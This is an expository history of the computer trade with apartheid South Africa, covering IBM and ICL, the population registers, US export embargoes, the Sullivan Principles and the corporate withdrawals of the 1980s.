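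The booklet also made a weaker accusation against IBM. A 1980 South African computer handbook advertised an IBM software package called "Law Enforcement System", and NARMIC took this as evidence that IBM had been supplying the police. According to Conrad, an IBM representative did not at first deny that the package was on sale in South Africa. IBM denied it only after the matter became public, and could not explain the advertisement. The US Commerce Department investigated.

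Edwards and Hecht think the accusation improbable because mainframe software of that period ran only on its own maker's machines, and the police used ICL computers. This is a good argument about police headquarters, but it does not quite rule out use by a local authority with an IBM machine, such as those Conrad named in Randfontein and Newcastle. However, campaigners had no proof that any South African police department had used the package, or even a description of what it did.

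### Testing the campaigners' claims

Edwards and Hecht relied mainly on the pass department's annual reports, which show the bureau's workload year by year, and on about two dozen interviews that Edwards recorded in 2004 with current and former government officials and computer industry staff of all races. The interviewees agreed that computers mainly helped clerks enter new records and correct old ones, and did little, if anything, to help the police enforce the law.

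People who ran or supplied these systems had an obvious reason to play down their part in repression, and IBM's Clarke was among those interviewed. Edwards and Hecht call the interviews "far from sufficient to prove" the point. The annual reports are a useful check because the officials who wrote them had the opposite incentive, to show how effective their bureau was. As late as 1975 the officials complained of a "critical shortage of manpower" and recorded 34,000 hours of overtime.

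The figure of 300,000 sets a year and the police complaints come from the period before the bureau had a computer, so they cannot show how well it worked afterwards. The later annual reports are more mixed than the overall verdict suggests. From the mid-1960s the bureau handled between one and two million sets of prints a year and reported identifying 100,000 to 200,000 people from them. Its technicians also testified in one or two hundred court cases a year, so this slow, paper-based work was of some use to prosecutors.

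The best argument against the campaigners' account is that mass arrests began before the register was computerised. Pass-law prosecutions reached their recorded peak in 1967/8, when the bureau had barely begun to put its register on tape.

How the police used computers against political opponents is much less clear. Edwards and Hecht think that databases may have helped the police draw up lists of people to watch or arrest, but that informers, many of them recruited through detention and torture, were more important. The records that could settle the question are mostly gone. Around 1992, when it became clear that democracy was coming, the police destroyed most of their files, including computer files on individuals. In 1998 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission located eleven police data tapes at headquarters, but they later disappeared. When an archive asked about them in 2006, the police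 swore in an affidavit that they could not find the tapes but had given printouts to the National Archives. Nobody has been able to find the printouts.

Edwards also filed requests under South Africa's access to information law. Some went unanswered and the others produced nothing significant. One police administrator laughed at a request for records from before 1990 and told Edwards, "You're never going to get that." The security police probably did not make serious use of these machines, but no firmer conclusion is possible, and the police are largely responsible for that uncertainty.

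### How a bad system could still serve the state

Edwards and Hecht also argue that a computer system can be politically useful even if it fails at its official task. They call the use of technical projects to pursue political aims "technopolitics".

Once the apartheid government treated control of Black people's movements as a record-keeping problem, each breakdown looked like a reason to buy better equipment. Officials could discuss staffing, punch cards and tape without discussing whether the state should register people by race at all.

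Because the new computerised register behind the Book of Life covered white people too, the government could present the whole arrangement as the ordinary paperwork of a modern country and compare itself with Sweden. A computerised population register also made a homeland look more like a real state. The government helped the homelands build offices with computers, apparently starting with Bophuthatswana in 1973, and encouraged them to issue their own identity documents.

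ICL's Starkey made a commercial version of the same argument in 1978, saying that computers ensured that "correct standards are applied". This wrongly implied that the trouble with the pass authorities was inconsistent clerks.

Edwards and Hecht have good evidence that officials and suppliers talked this way, but less evidence that it persuaded anyone. They accept that by 1970 the main audience was white South Africans. Their argument is hard to disprove, because a register that worked well would have served the state too. Even so, it explains why a government kept spending money for decades on a fingerprint collection that its own minister had called worthless, which the backlog alone cannot explain.

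Edwards and Hecht do not accept the conclusion, convenient for suppliers, that the machines did no harm because the registers performed poorly. They found that the activists had exaggerated what police computers could do "but not their goals", since the government did want total surveillance of the Black population. A supplier that signed the contract in 1966 or 1970 could not have known that the system would perform poorly.

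### The ICL strike

ICL came under pressure in Britain in 1978. The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Annual Report October 1977* (1978) records that the *Sunday Times* ran a series of articles that August on ICL's sales to the South African police and military, partly using information from the movement. The movement published its pamphlet in October, aimed partly at ICL's employees.

The same year, some 2,000 ICL workers in Britain went on strike over the company's sales to the South African police. Edwards and Hecht report the strike in a single sentence, without giving a source, the month or how long it lasted. It probably happened late in the year, because in June ICL was still claiming that nobody in Britain had pressed it to reduce its business in South Africa, and the October pamphlet does not mention a strike. If the number is right, about ten times as many people went on strike as had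 attended the Polaroid rally of 1970, which called for a boycott.

The pamphlet asked ICL to publish a full list of the computers it had supplied to South African state agencies, to stop selling to the police, the military and related departments, and to begin withdrawing from the country. It also asked the company to stop servicing the machines those departments already had. That demand addressed a weakness in Polaroid's ban, which had done nothing about cameras already in the country. A mainframe needed maintenance for years, and its owner could not simply switch to another maker's software. But local companies could do some of the repairs, and by 1982 they were doing much of this work on the military's American computers.

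The campaigners also targeted the British government, which owned 24.4 per cent of ICL through the National Enterprise Board. They wanted ministers to use the shares to stop the company expanding in South Africa and then make it leave. They also wanted Britain to treat computers as covered by the United Nations arms embargo.

There is no sign that the strike or the campaign changed ICL's sales. In October 1978 the company's chairman, Tom Hudson, said it was weighing the "pros and cons" of manufacturing in South Africa. By about 1981 ICL was the main supplier of computers to the police.

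IBM responded more to its critics, although it faced no comparable strike. Activist shareholders had put resolutions on South Africa to every annual meeting since 1972. From the late 1970s the company recruited and trained Black staff as systems engineers, and by the mid-1980s it had Black executives dealing with white customers. It also refused to enforce toilet segregation rules. Edwards and Hecht accept that IBM did some of this to hold off sanctions, but point out that many Black and Coloured executives in the later South African computer industry got their first training there. IBM kept the Interior Department as a customer throughout these reforms and did not sell its South African subsidiary until 1986.

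ICL also had a commercial reason to stay. From 1978 the United States barred American companies from selling computers to the South African police and military. Britain did not impose the same ban on British companies, so ICL could compete for orders that its largest rival had to turn down.

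## US limits on computer sales to the South African police and military

IBM and ICL faced different rules after 1978 because their governments interpreted the same phrase in a United Nations arms embargo differently. Security Council Resolution 418, adopted on 4 November 1977, required member states to stop supplying South Africa with "arms and related matériel of all types" (matériel means military equipment and supplies). It listed weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, equipment for paramilitary police and spare parts as examples, but not computers, and gave no test for what counted as "related".

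Edwards and Hecht think the vagueness was deliberate. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and West Germany had drafted the resolution as a substitute for the stronger sanctions African states wanted. The day after the vote, the State Department told American embassies in Africa to "avoid interpreting" the text.

President Carter's administration interpreted the resolution as covering mainframes and minicomputers, but British ministers classed computers as "normal commercial trade", even when the buyer was the police. Abdul Minty, a leading campaigner for the arms embargo, complained about this difference at a conference in August 1978. A report in the Anti-Apartheid Movement Archives lists Britain's definition of the phrase first among the loopholes in British controls.

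Each reading had some logic. ICL said the South African police wanted its machines mainly for office work, and few people would consider a payroll system a weapon. But an army also needs records to keep its vehicles and guns supplied, and in the early 1970s the Nixon administration had approved the sale of American computers to South Africa to keep inventories of military supplies.

### The rule of February 1978

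On 28 November 1977 Carter ordered an end to American sales to the South African police and military. The Commerce Department, which had to write the regulation, asked for an exception. Its secretary, Juanita Kreps, argued that American firms would otherwise have to break servicing contracts and so damage their reputation for reliability. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the firms two months and, in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1978), told Commerce to have exporters warn their customers to find other arrangements by then.

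The rule took effect on 16 February 1978, according to the Federal Register (1978). *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979), a law journal article, reproduces its wording. The embargo applied to "any commodity" if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that it would be sold to, or used by or for, "military or police entities". It therefore covered computers whether or not they counted as military equipment, along with ordinary goods such as typewriters.

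The words "has reason to know" meant that a seller could not escape the rule just by failing to ask. The rule also reached beyond finished goods:

- Companies could not export anything for servicing equipment that the police or military owned, controlled or used.
- Manufacturers abroad could not put American parts into products if they knew, or had reason to know, that the police or military would get them.
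- Exporters of certain technical data had to tell South African recipients in writing that nothing made directly from the data could go to the police or military.

In September 1978 the Commerce Department explained that "military and police" included the prisons department, highway patrolmen and the Bureau of State Security, which handled internal security. The terms did not cover the National Institute of Defence Research unless the exporter knew or had reason to know that the work was for the military or police.

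The embargo did not cover the civilian departments that ran the population registers, so IBM could keep the Interior Department as a customer. In 1982 Conrad counted at least four American computers, made by Burroughs, NCR and Mohawk Data Sciences, available to the regional boards that administered the pass laws.

### Reagan's changes and the 1986 Act

On 1 March 1982 the Commerce Department, now under President Reagan, relaxed the rule. It said it was removing controls that hurt American business while "having little, if any, impact on South African adherence to apartheid". Conrad set out the main changes:

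- The police and military could generally buy personal computers, communications equipment and some other goods, provided that these did not contribute "significantly" to their work.
- Foreign manufacturers could generally sell them systems with American components, as long as these made up no more than 20 per cent of the whole.
- Commerce would look favourably on computer exports to most other state agencies unless the machines would be used "to enforce the South African policy of apartheid".

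Nobody had defined "significantly", and an official at the export office admitted that the department had no criteria for judging how useful an item would be to the security forces. The official said the department would develop criteria "on an ad-hoc basis".

*U.S. Exports to South Africa* (1982), published the same day by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued for loosening the controls. In it, Ian Butterfield called the Carter rule unenforceable because no embassy official could be expected to spot an American part inside a West German aircraft or a Japanese computer. He also wanted concessions to offer Pretoria in the negotiations over independence for Namibia, which South Africa controlled. Opponents saw the change as a political signal. In *Disapproval of New Trade Policy with South Africa* (1982), Representative George Crockett of Michigan told the House that the new rules undermined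 the spirit of the UN embargo even if they did not break its letter.

Commerce revised and clarified the rules that September. Edwards and Hecht report that in 1983 the administration identified five "apartheid-enforcing agencies" that could not buy computers. The regulations show that the restrictions had begun to loosen in March 1982, although Edwards and Hecht date the loosening to the 1983 list. The list gave exporters names to check instead of requiring them to judge how a buyer would use a machine. This made the rules simpler for honest sellers, but it also made buying simpler for the South African government, which could order through any agency not on the list.

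By 1985 a majority in Congress was pressing for sanctions. On 9 September Reagan signed an executive order, which the Federal Register printed as *Prohibiting Trade and Certain Other Transactions Involving South Africa* (1985). From 11 October it banned exports of computers, software, and goods or technology for servicing computers to:

- the military
- the police
- the prison system
- the national security agencies
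- the state arms maker ARMSCOR, its subsidiaries, and the weapons research of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- the authorities that administered "the black passbook and similar controls"
- any other agency that enforced apartheid
- any local, regional or homeland body that did the work of one of these

The order also authorised the U.S. Department of Commerce to set up a system for checking who ended up using exported computers. The department's *Export Controls On The Republic Of South Africa* (1987) collects the regulations, which date from November 1985 and January 1987.

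Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over Reagan's veto on 2 October 1986. Section 304 repeated the 1985 order's list of barred agencies with small changes and again covered software and servicing. American companies could sell computers to other South African state bodies only if a system was in place to verify how they were used. A president could have cancelled the 1985 order at will, whereas the Act set conditions for lifting the ban. Controls on sales to the military and police remained until June 1994, a few weeks after apartheid ended. The Commerce Department removed them after the UN Security Council had lifted the arms embargo at the new government's request, according to the Federal Register notice *Exports to South Africa; Removal of Foreign Policy Controls* (1994).

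### Ways round the rules

The widest gap in the 1978 rule was for goods that American companies made abroad. A 1978 survey in the African Activist Archive found that American companies sold and serviced computers in South Africa but made none there. Stephen Orphen, an industry analyst quoted by Conrad, estimated that foreign subsidiaries made over 70 per cent of the computer equipment that American multinationals sold in South Africa. If a subsidiary in Europe built a machine without American parts or technology, the multinational could legally sell it to the South African army.

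The big American firms had factories abroad before 1978, so Orphen's figure does not show how much production had moved because of the ban. Diplomatic cables are better evidence. In August 1979 the US embassy in South Africa cabled Washington that most American firms had kept up their sales "by shifting to non-U.S. sources for components". An October 1978 cable described a secret South African study. According to the cable, multinationals had already planned to disguise their dealings with help from affiliates in other countries.

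The US government could have tried to close this gap. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* noted that Congress had recently worded an emergency-powers law to reach foreign subsidiaries. The obstacle was partly diplomatic. According to a 1985 White House paper in the Reagan Library, the administration left foreign subsidiaries out of its ban on bank loans to avoid difficulties with American allies.

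South Africa's State Tender Board bought equipment for several departments, including the military, so an American exporter might see only the board's name on an order. Conrad argued that the board could also conceal the real user from export officials. He gave no example of a computer that reached the police or army this way, but the method is plausible, and a successful case would have left little trace abroad.

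South Africa's arms industry could buy American computers openly, because the 1978 rule barred direct sales to ARMSCOR but exempted its subsidiaries. Conrad knew of nine subsidiaries and had heard of others that the government kept secret. One made artillery and another made explosives. A third, Atlas Aircraft, received a Univac computer from the American firm Sperry in autumn 1981, in a sale the Reagan administration had approved. Private military suppliers could also buy from American companies. Sandock-Austral, which built armoured vehicles and naval strike craft for the security forces, had Burroughs equipment.

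Companies could also supply the military through maintenance. South Africa's armed forces had bought IBM equipment before the ban and used it to plan battles and manage troop movements. After local companies took over much of the servicing, an exporter could not lawfully send those companies American parts if it had reason to know the parts would go into military machines. But the multinationals could still supply parts from outside the United States, even directly to the military.

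The best-documented diversion passed through Britain. In 1978 the South African police received a computer system that ICL had assembled in the United Kingdom with nine disc storage units made by the American company Control Data. The *Washington Post* reported the shipment in March 1979, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation. Control Data denied responsibility, and three years later Conrad had no outcome of the investigation to report.

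Under the 1978 rule, Control Data's liability depended on whether it had reason to know where ICL would send the discs. ICL knew, because the police were its customer. The American rule also applied to companies that re-exported American goods, so ICL, rather than Control Data, may have broken it, while complying with Resolution 418 as the British government read it. The 1982 revision made similar sales generally lawful if American components made up no more than a fifth of the system.

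South African law could also undermine US restrictions on computers sold to legitimate buyers. A 1970 statute let the government seize any goods it thought necessary for national security, and the Defence Act let the military commandeer equipment to suppress internal disorder, so a bank that bought a computer in good faith could not guarantee that the army would never take it. The Official Secrets Act made it risky for a subsidiary to report security matters to its American parent, and even trying to enforce American restrictions on use may have been illegal in some circumstances.

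In testimony from April 1985, which South African History Online reproduces, a Reagan administration official said the government regularly checked buyers such as the Post Office, the Reserve Bank and the Electricity Supply Commission before licensing sales. The official knew of no violations, and said the administration had also insisted on its right to inspect machines after a sale. But the checks covered buyers who had applied openly for a licence, so they could not have found discs inside a British computer. Outsiders could not check either, because Commerce normally disclosed only a general description of the goods, their total value and the country they went to.

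The 1979 article suggested that Congress could adopt a cheaper remedy by making exporters publish a certified annual report covering their foreign subsidiaries, how they looked for violations, and whether they had found any. A 1977 law on foreign bribery already imposed similar reporting requirements on American companies.

### Whether the embargo failed

The embargo did not keep computers away from the South African police, who used ICL machines before it and bought new ones during it. It also did not shrink the American share of the market. Conrad found that by 1980 American companies had 75 per cent of computer sales in South Africa and 77 per cent of rentals. He wrote that the "computer siege" South African businessmen had feared never fully materialised.

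The market figures are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the 1978 rule banned sales only to the police and military, leaving banks, mines and most government departments free to buy. They do show that Washington had more leverage than Butterfield acknowledged. He argued that sanctions were futile because the United States supplied only 16.5 per cent of South Africa's imports, but American companies dominated the trade in computers, which South Africa did not make.

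Bartlett (1985), in *What's Wrong With Trade Sanctions*, wrote that sanctions usually make the target more self-sufficient and more determined. *Sanctions on South Africa* concluded that the economic sanctions of the mid-1980s probably had a very small role in ending apartheid, and that their main effect was psychological. Neither argument is specifically about computers, and Bartlett's prediction fits computer sales poorly, since the South African police kept buying from Britain's ICL instead of turning to a local maker.

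It is harder to show that the embargo raised costs. It clearly caused inconvenience, since companies looked for parts elsewhere, the military had to find new repairers, and IBM could not compete for police orders. But there are no figures for what this cost the South African state. American aircraft sales to South Africa suggest that strict licensing could have an effect. They averaged more than $170 million a year from 1974 to 1976, then fell to $13 million in the first half of 1977, when the new administration began to apply the existing rules more strictly. However, a few large orders can change such figures greatly, and aircraft are much easier to trace than disc drives.

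The strongest argument for the embargo is that it shaped later sanctions. Edwards and Hecht argue that it turned a dispute about apartheid into one about which technologies South Africa should be allowed to have, and that campaigners then pushed to restrict more of them. The regulations support this. By 1985 the ban covered ARMSCOR's subsidiaries, pass offices and homeland governments, all of which could buy American computers under the 1978 rule. It still did not cover the own products of US companies' foreign subsidiaries.

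Edwards and Hecht go further and conclude that the campaigners' strategy "had worked", because IBM and most other American companies left soon after the 1986 Act. But those departures also had other causes, including the uprising in South Africa's townships and the wider sanctions movement in Congress. The 1985 White House paper supports a more modest version of the claim. It described the computer ban to Reagan as something his administration had already been doing "for several years", which made the ban one of the easier parts of the sanctions package for him to accept.

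## The Sullivan Principles: staying in South Africa on conditions

The American export rules of 1978 barred sales to the South African police and military but let some 350 US companies keep operating in the country. From 1977 many of them followed the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code on the treatment of Black employees. The code was the best-known example of staying on conditions, and for ten years American companies offered it to their critics as an alternative to withdrawal.

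### From General Motors' board to a code

Leon Sullivan came from West Virginia coal country and became pastor of Zion Baptist Church in Philadelphia in 1950, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*. In 1962 he and several hundred other clergymen started a consumer boycott that led 300 business owners to promise jobs to unemployed Black people. Two years later he founded a job-training programme, which had 160 centres by the late 1970s. Huber (1984) describes this early career in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a Heritage Foundation paper hostile to much of his later work.

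General Motors invited Sullivan onto its board when campaigners were pressing it to appoint Black directors. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) describes his first meeting as a director, in May 1971, where an Episcopal bishop presented the church's resolution asking the company to leave South Africa. Sullivan gave an impromptu speech and voted for the resolution. Charles Stuart Mott, the company's 95-year-old patriarch, had attended these meetings since 1913 and had never seen a director vote against management. The resolution won 1.29 per cent of the shares voted, and the other directors snubbed Sullivan for months.

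The Harvard Crimson reported in 1983 that, by 1975, Sullivan had not persuaded a single company to withdraw from South Africa. When he visited the country that year, American managers and a few moderate Black leaders urged him to ask companies to provide American working conditions there instead. In January 1976 he invited IBM's chairman, General Motors' chief executive and 17 other executives to help him write a code. The executives insisted that the code comply with South African law, and several large companies apparently refused to accept any mention of trade unions.

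Sullivan published the code on 1 March 1977 with the backing of twelve companies. Its conditions on pay and training were much like those Polaroid had imposed on its distributor in 1971, but they applied to a group of employers.

### What the principles required

The original text was six lines long, and Sullivan expanded it in four "amplifications", in 1978, 1979, 1982 and 1984. The duties below come from the 1984 version, which survives with a letter that Sullivan (1985) wrote to Representative George Crockett.

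1. Desegregated eating, comfort and work facilities. Companies had to take down racial signs and open canteens and toilets to everyone.
2. Fair employment practices. Companies had to give all employees the same terms and benefits, set up a complaints procedure and support Black workers' right to join unions.
3. Equal pay for equal or comparable work. The lowest wage had to be well above the local subsistence level.
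4. Training to prepare "substantial numbers" of Black and other non-white workers for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs.
5. More Black and other non-white managers and supervisors. Companies had to find and recruit candidates as well as train them.
6. Better lives outside work. Companies had to help with housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health care.

The first version of the principles asked mostly for changes that managers could make quietly. In April 1977 Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan that nearly all its "whites-only" signs were down. One remained on a women's toilet in its Johannesburg office, where the company said it was "feeling [its] way" because of resistance and because it shared the building.

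Later versions made more political demands. The 1978 text, reproduced in *The Sullivan Principles* (Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte), already asked companies to acknowledge Black workers' right to form unions, although *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code in South African workplaces, dates that clause to 1979. The 1979 version asked companies to support changes to the pass laws so that migrant workers could live with their families. In 1984 Sullivan added a general duty to "support the ending of all apartheid laws" and to support Black workers' freedom to look for jobs anywhere. The signatories adopted the change unanimously that December, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985), and it became known as the seventh principle. An executive who helped draft it said the political atmosphere had probably made it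 easier to accept.

Companies therefore had to speak against the laws, but nothing in the code told them to break one or to turn away a customer.

### How the grading worked

Signatories paid an annual fee, which in 1984 ranged from $1,000 to $7,000 depending on their worldwide sales, and completed a yearly questionnaire of 55 pages and more than 100 questions. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the answers. The companies had first planned to publish only a composite progress report, but large investors wanted to know about individual firms, so the consultants began publishing grades. Category I meant "making good progress", Category II meant "making progress", and Category III was a failing grade.

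Most of the answers went straight from local managers to the consultants. Accountants checked some figures, such as payrolls, but spending on community projects was the only principle that the consultants graded entirely on verified data. The consultants did not ask unions, employees or the recipients of company grants for their views.

The grades could be odd, and Reid Weedon, who ran the grading, admitted that he was "comparing apples and potatoes". Loctite failed in 1982 partly because it paid two partially disabled employees $10 a month less than the code's minimum. Weedon visited the plant and agreed with how Loctite had treated them, but left the grade unchanged. BorgWarner failed in 1980, the year it agreed to negotiate with a Black union at its plant. Colgate-Palmolive received the top grade although it refused to meet its workers' union.

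The grades still mattered because investors used them. In 1977 Harvard adopted a policy of "selective investment", keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform in South Africa, and other universities followed. Sullivan's code was the only available measure. In 1982 Connecticut passed the first state law on divestment from South Africa, which later required pension funds to sell their shares in companies without a passing grade. By 1986 about twenty states had some kind of divestment law or policy, according to the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986).

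Signing the principles was an easy requirement to meet. In early 1985 North Carolina held investments in 61 companies with South African business, and all but ten had signed. A state legislative committee drafted a bill that exempted every signatory, then in December 1986 limited the exemption to signatories with a passing grade. Even then, few would have lost the exemption, because most signatories passed each year.

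Seidman notes that changes in a company's grade did not greatly affect its share price. Even so, many multinationals tied their South African managers' bonuses to the grades, which suggests that head offices worried about large investors selling.

### Signatories, spending and workers

The code's best-known critique, *One Step--in the Wrong Direction* (Schmidt, 1982), took its figures from the consultants' own fifth report, dated October 1981. The table combines these figures with later ones from supporters and critics of the code.

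| Date | Signatories | Employees of all races | Community spending since 1977 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | 12 | – | – | Sullivan |
| Later in 1977 | 78 | – | – | Seidman |
| October 1981 | 144 | 83,133 | – | Schmidt |
| 1983 | 146, of which 30 lost their status | about 66,000 | $78 million | Huber |
| November 1984 | 128 | – | – | Sullivan |
| June 1985 | 157 | – | – | Multinational Monitor |

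In 1981 the signatories employed 39,183 Black workers, 0.6 per cent of the country's Black workforce. Including Coloured and Indian workers raises the share to 0.7 per cent. By 1983 recession and company departures had cut the signatories' total employment by about a fifth. If the racial mix had not changed, about 31,000 of the remaining employees were Black, roughly half a per cent of the Black workforce. American companies that had not signed employed another 33,000 people of all races, so the code covered about two-thirds of the people who worked for American firms.

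Counts of signatories conflict, perhaps because some lists include companies that had signed but not reported. Seidman gives 112 for 1985. Estimates of spending differ more widely. Seidman puts it at more than $15 million from 1977 to June 1985, but Huber cites a figure of $22.4 million for 1983 alone from the signatories' own organisation. The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* puts the total at $200 million by December 1986. The higher figures are consistent with each other, though they probably all come from the companies.

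### The case for staying

Supporters of the code argued that a company could not abolish apartheid but could stop practising it. The argument had force because foreign employers often discriminated when no law required it. By 1983 all but one of the reporting signatories had desegregated their facilities, and all had common medical, pension and insurance plans. In the year to June 1981, wages for Black, Coloured and Indian employees rose seven per cent more than wages for white employees. The signatories also reported that more than 35,000 Black people had received scholarships or tuition refunds in 1983 and that 50,000 had taken part in job training.

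Some workers valued the code. S. J. Ragoo wrote to Sullivan in 1983 that Black people saw it as "a ray of sunshine". Pat Horn, a white union activist who taught factory workers to read, recalled that employees of American multinationals generally fared better than those of South African firms.

IBM's training of Black systems engineers is the best example in computing of a benefit that could outlast a classroom or an ambulance, because the engineers could take their skills to their next employer.

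Companies also warned that their replacements would do less. Weedon described a South African managing director who had raised his company's grade from the bottom to the top. The next day its American parent announced it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate, and the new owners told him to stop running it "as a charitable institution". Exxon said companies like itself had helped bring about Black unions and the repeal of the ban on mixed marriages. A Union Carbide spokesperson called withdrawal "largely symbolic".

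The Exxon claim is hard to support. In 1979 a government commission led by Nic Wiehahn recommended that the state recognise unions with Black members, and a committee of Sullivan's signatories reported that the code had helped inspire it. But the commission was also responding to a wave of strikes that began in 1973, the 1976 Soweto uprising and a shortage of skilled labour. The consultants never tested the companies' claim that they had set an example for South African employers.

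### Did the code change the companies?

Bernasek and Porter (1997), in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, examined employment growth, wages and promotion into supervisory and management jobs for non-white employees at a sample of signatories. They judged the code's impact "modest at best". They studied only signatories, and no published study appears to compare signatories with similar American companies that did not sign.

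The companies that signed the Sullivan Principles may have been more willing to reform in the first place. General Motors had started its training programme before the code existed, and the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet said it had integrated its South African operation without signing.

A South African survey of 282 firms, 74 of them multinationals, came closer to a comparison. It found above-average support for trade unions among foreign-owned firms, but did not separate signatories from other foreign companies. In the 1980s, South African union activists gave an account that agreed with Seidman's. They said signatories were no more likely than other multinationals to let union stewards move freely around a plant, and no less likely to call the police during a strike.

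The share of Black, Coloured and Indian people among signatories' supervisors rose slowly, from 3 per cent in 1977 to 16 per cent in 1993. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that increase would have happened without the Principles, especially since the South African economy needed more skilled workers than its white population could provide.

### The case against the code

Critics mainly objected that better workplaces left the political system intact. Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, wanted apartheid dismantled and told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable." Pik Botha, South Africa's foreign minister, had accepted the code. In 1979 he campaigned for Parliament on ending "petty apartheid", such as separate facilities, while defending forced removals and the homelands.

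Schmidt also showed that the code's equality rules could mean little in practice. Equal pay for equal work did not help people who were kept out of the better jobs. In 1981, 72 per cent of the signatories' Black employees did unskilled or semi-skilled work, compared with 3 per cent of their white employees. White people held 97 per cent of the managers' posts, and only 34 Black employees across all the signatories were training to become managers. The pay gap could also widen even when Black wages grew faster. In South African manufacturing, white pay was 4.3 times Black pay in 1979, so a white worker could receive a smaller percentage rise and still gain more money.

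The code had no rule about what a company sold or to whom. IBM could train Black engineers and run the Interior Department's racial register without breaching any of the principles. Signatories also still paid taxes to the South African state, and under the National Key Points Act of 1980 the government could order important businesses to cooperate with the army during unrest. A subsidiary could not tell its American parent that the government had designated it a "key point". Critics who objected to this were right, and supporters of the code mostly responded by talking about how companies treated their staff.

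Critics also argued that signing gave companies a reason to stay. In a 1985 survey of the fifty largest American industrial companies, most of those doing business in South Africa were quick to mention that they had signed and earned high grades. FOSATU, a federation of Black, Coloured and Indian unions, called the code "camouflage for employers". Good evidence supports part of this charge, since Harvard and several states used the code to decide which shares they could keep. But activists' demands for withdrawal also strengthened the code, because each new protest gave companies a reason to accept stricter terms.

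Both sides recognised a flaw in the grading system. Managers worked out that donations raised their grades, and Seidman found that companies competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances while giving less attention to other parts of the code. S. G. Marzullo of Mobil, who chaired the signatories' support group, wanted points for supplying qualified teachers as well as buildings.

Union recognition was a harder test of a company's commitment. In the three years after the Wiehahn report, only nine American companies signed recognition agreements with unions representing Black workers, yet 31 companies received the top grade in 1982. In November 1979 Ford fired more than 700 Black strikers in Port Elizabeth. The American consul in Johannesburg complained of "a deafening silence" from Sullivan. Sullivan wrote privately to Henry Ford II in support of the workers, and the company later rehired many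 of them.

Workers at Colgate used the code in a sixteen-month dispute in 1980 and 1981, when the company refused to negotiate with the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union, saying that it already paid well. Chris Bonner, a union organiser, wrote to Sullivan and quoted his principles against the company. A shop steward, Dusty Ngwane, told Black workers that the code entitled them to use the white changing room, though they still had to leave it when a foreman objected. In May 1981 the union called a national boycott of Colgate's soap and toothpaste, and its members later voted to strike. Colgate recognised the union that August. The boycott and the strike vote probably did more than the code, since Colgate had kept its grade while refusing to negotiate, but the union could use the code to hold the company to a published promise.

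### Sullivan's deadline

Sullivan had never presented the code as enough. In his April 1985 letter to Crockett he wrote that for six years he had also favoured a ban on new American investment, an end to bank loans to the South African government and economic sanctions. He wanted Congress to make the code compulsory and to take government contracts away from companies that ignored it. Huber objected that compulsion would overload companies with paperwork and drive them out of South Africa, and that tens of thousands of non-white workers would lose their jobs. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 included a similar code for companies with more than 25 employees, but the North Carolina commission considered it essentially unenforceable because it carried no penalty.

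In 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid, or he would call on American companies to leave. The government refused him a visa during that period. The deadline passed on 31 May 1987.

Three days later Sullivan asked the nearly 200 American companies still in the country to withdraw within nine months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, he said many companies had made great progress but "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". He hoped the companies would sell to owners who would promote equal opportunity. He also called for a US trade embargo and asked Congress to consider restraints on any country that moved in to fill the gap.

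A council of 104 chief executives regretted Sullivan's decision and promised to keep following the code while they remained in South Africa. Allan Murray of Mobil, one of the council's chairmen, said its members would have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether the code could survive without him, he replied that people had "kept the Ten Commandments without Moses". The State Department, like the council, wanted companies to stay.

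More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous eighteen months. The remaining signatories continued the grading until 1994, but it lost funding, independence and public attention, and few investors still relied on it.

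## The withdrawals of the 1980s and what they achieved

By June 1987, when Sullivan called on American companies to leave South Africa, many had already done so. The Investor Responsibility Research Center, a Washington group that tracked shareholder campaigns, estimated that 7 withdrew in 1984, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986. Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* (2005) cites these figures and adds that only 136 American companies reportedly remained in mid-1988, out of 350 to 400 at the start of 1984. But many of the companies that left kept supplying the country through new owners, so the number of departures is a poor measure of what South Africa lost.

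### Why companies left

Shareholder resolutions had the longest history, and IBM had faced one every year since 1972. In August 1986 alone, investors filed more than 170 with listed companies, according to Doerner's *South Africa Pullout Parade* (*Time*, October 1986). Some called only for a halt to new investment, others for complete withdrawal.

Divestment grew at the same time. Doerner counted at least 15 states and 116 colleges and universities that had sold their shares in companies with South African holdings or planned to. A few months later, Multinational Monitor's *Keeping the Profit in Apartheid* (1987) put the number of states at 19 and the universities' total sales at $7 billion. Some universities divested only in part. Yale agreed to sell its shares in companies that had not signed the Sullivan Principles, but kept about $385 million in others operating in South Africa.

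Under selective purchasing laws, cities refused to buy from companies that did business in South Africa, or put them at a disadvantage when they bid. Thirty-two of the 70 American cities that had taken some action by early 1987 had such rules. These laws threatened companies more directly than divestment did, because losing a city's orders reduced a company's revenue.

Foreign banks caused the most sudden damage to the South African economy. In September 1984 a new constitution gave Coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of Parliament but still excluded Black people, and protests spread across the country. By 1985 loans made up more than 60 per cent of South Africa's foreign liabilities, and 70 per cent of those loans fell due within a year. American banks withdrew about $1 billion in the first half of 1985. The government then froze some of its debt repayments, and in March 1987 it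 agreed a three-year rescheduling with its foreign creditors.

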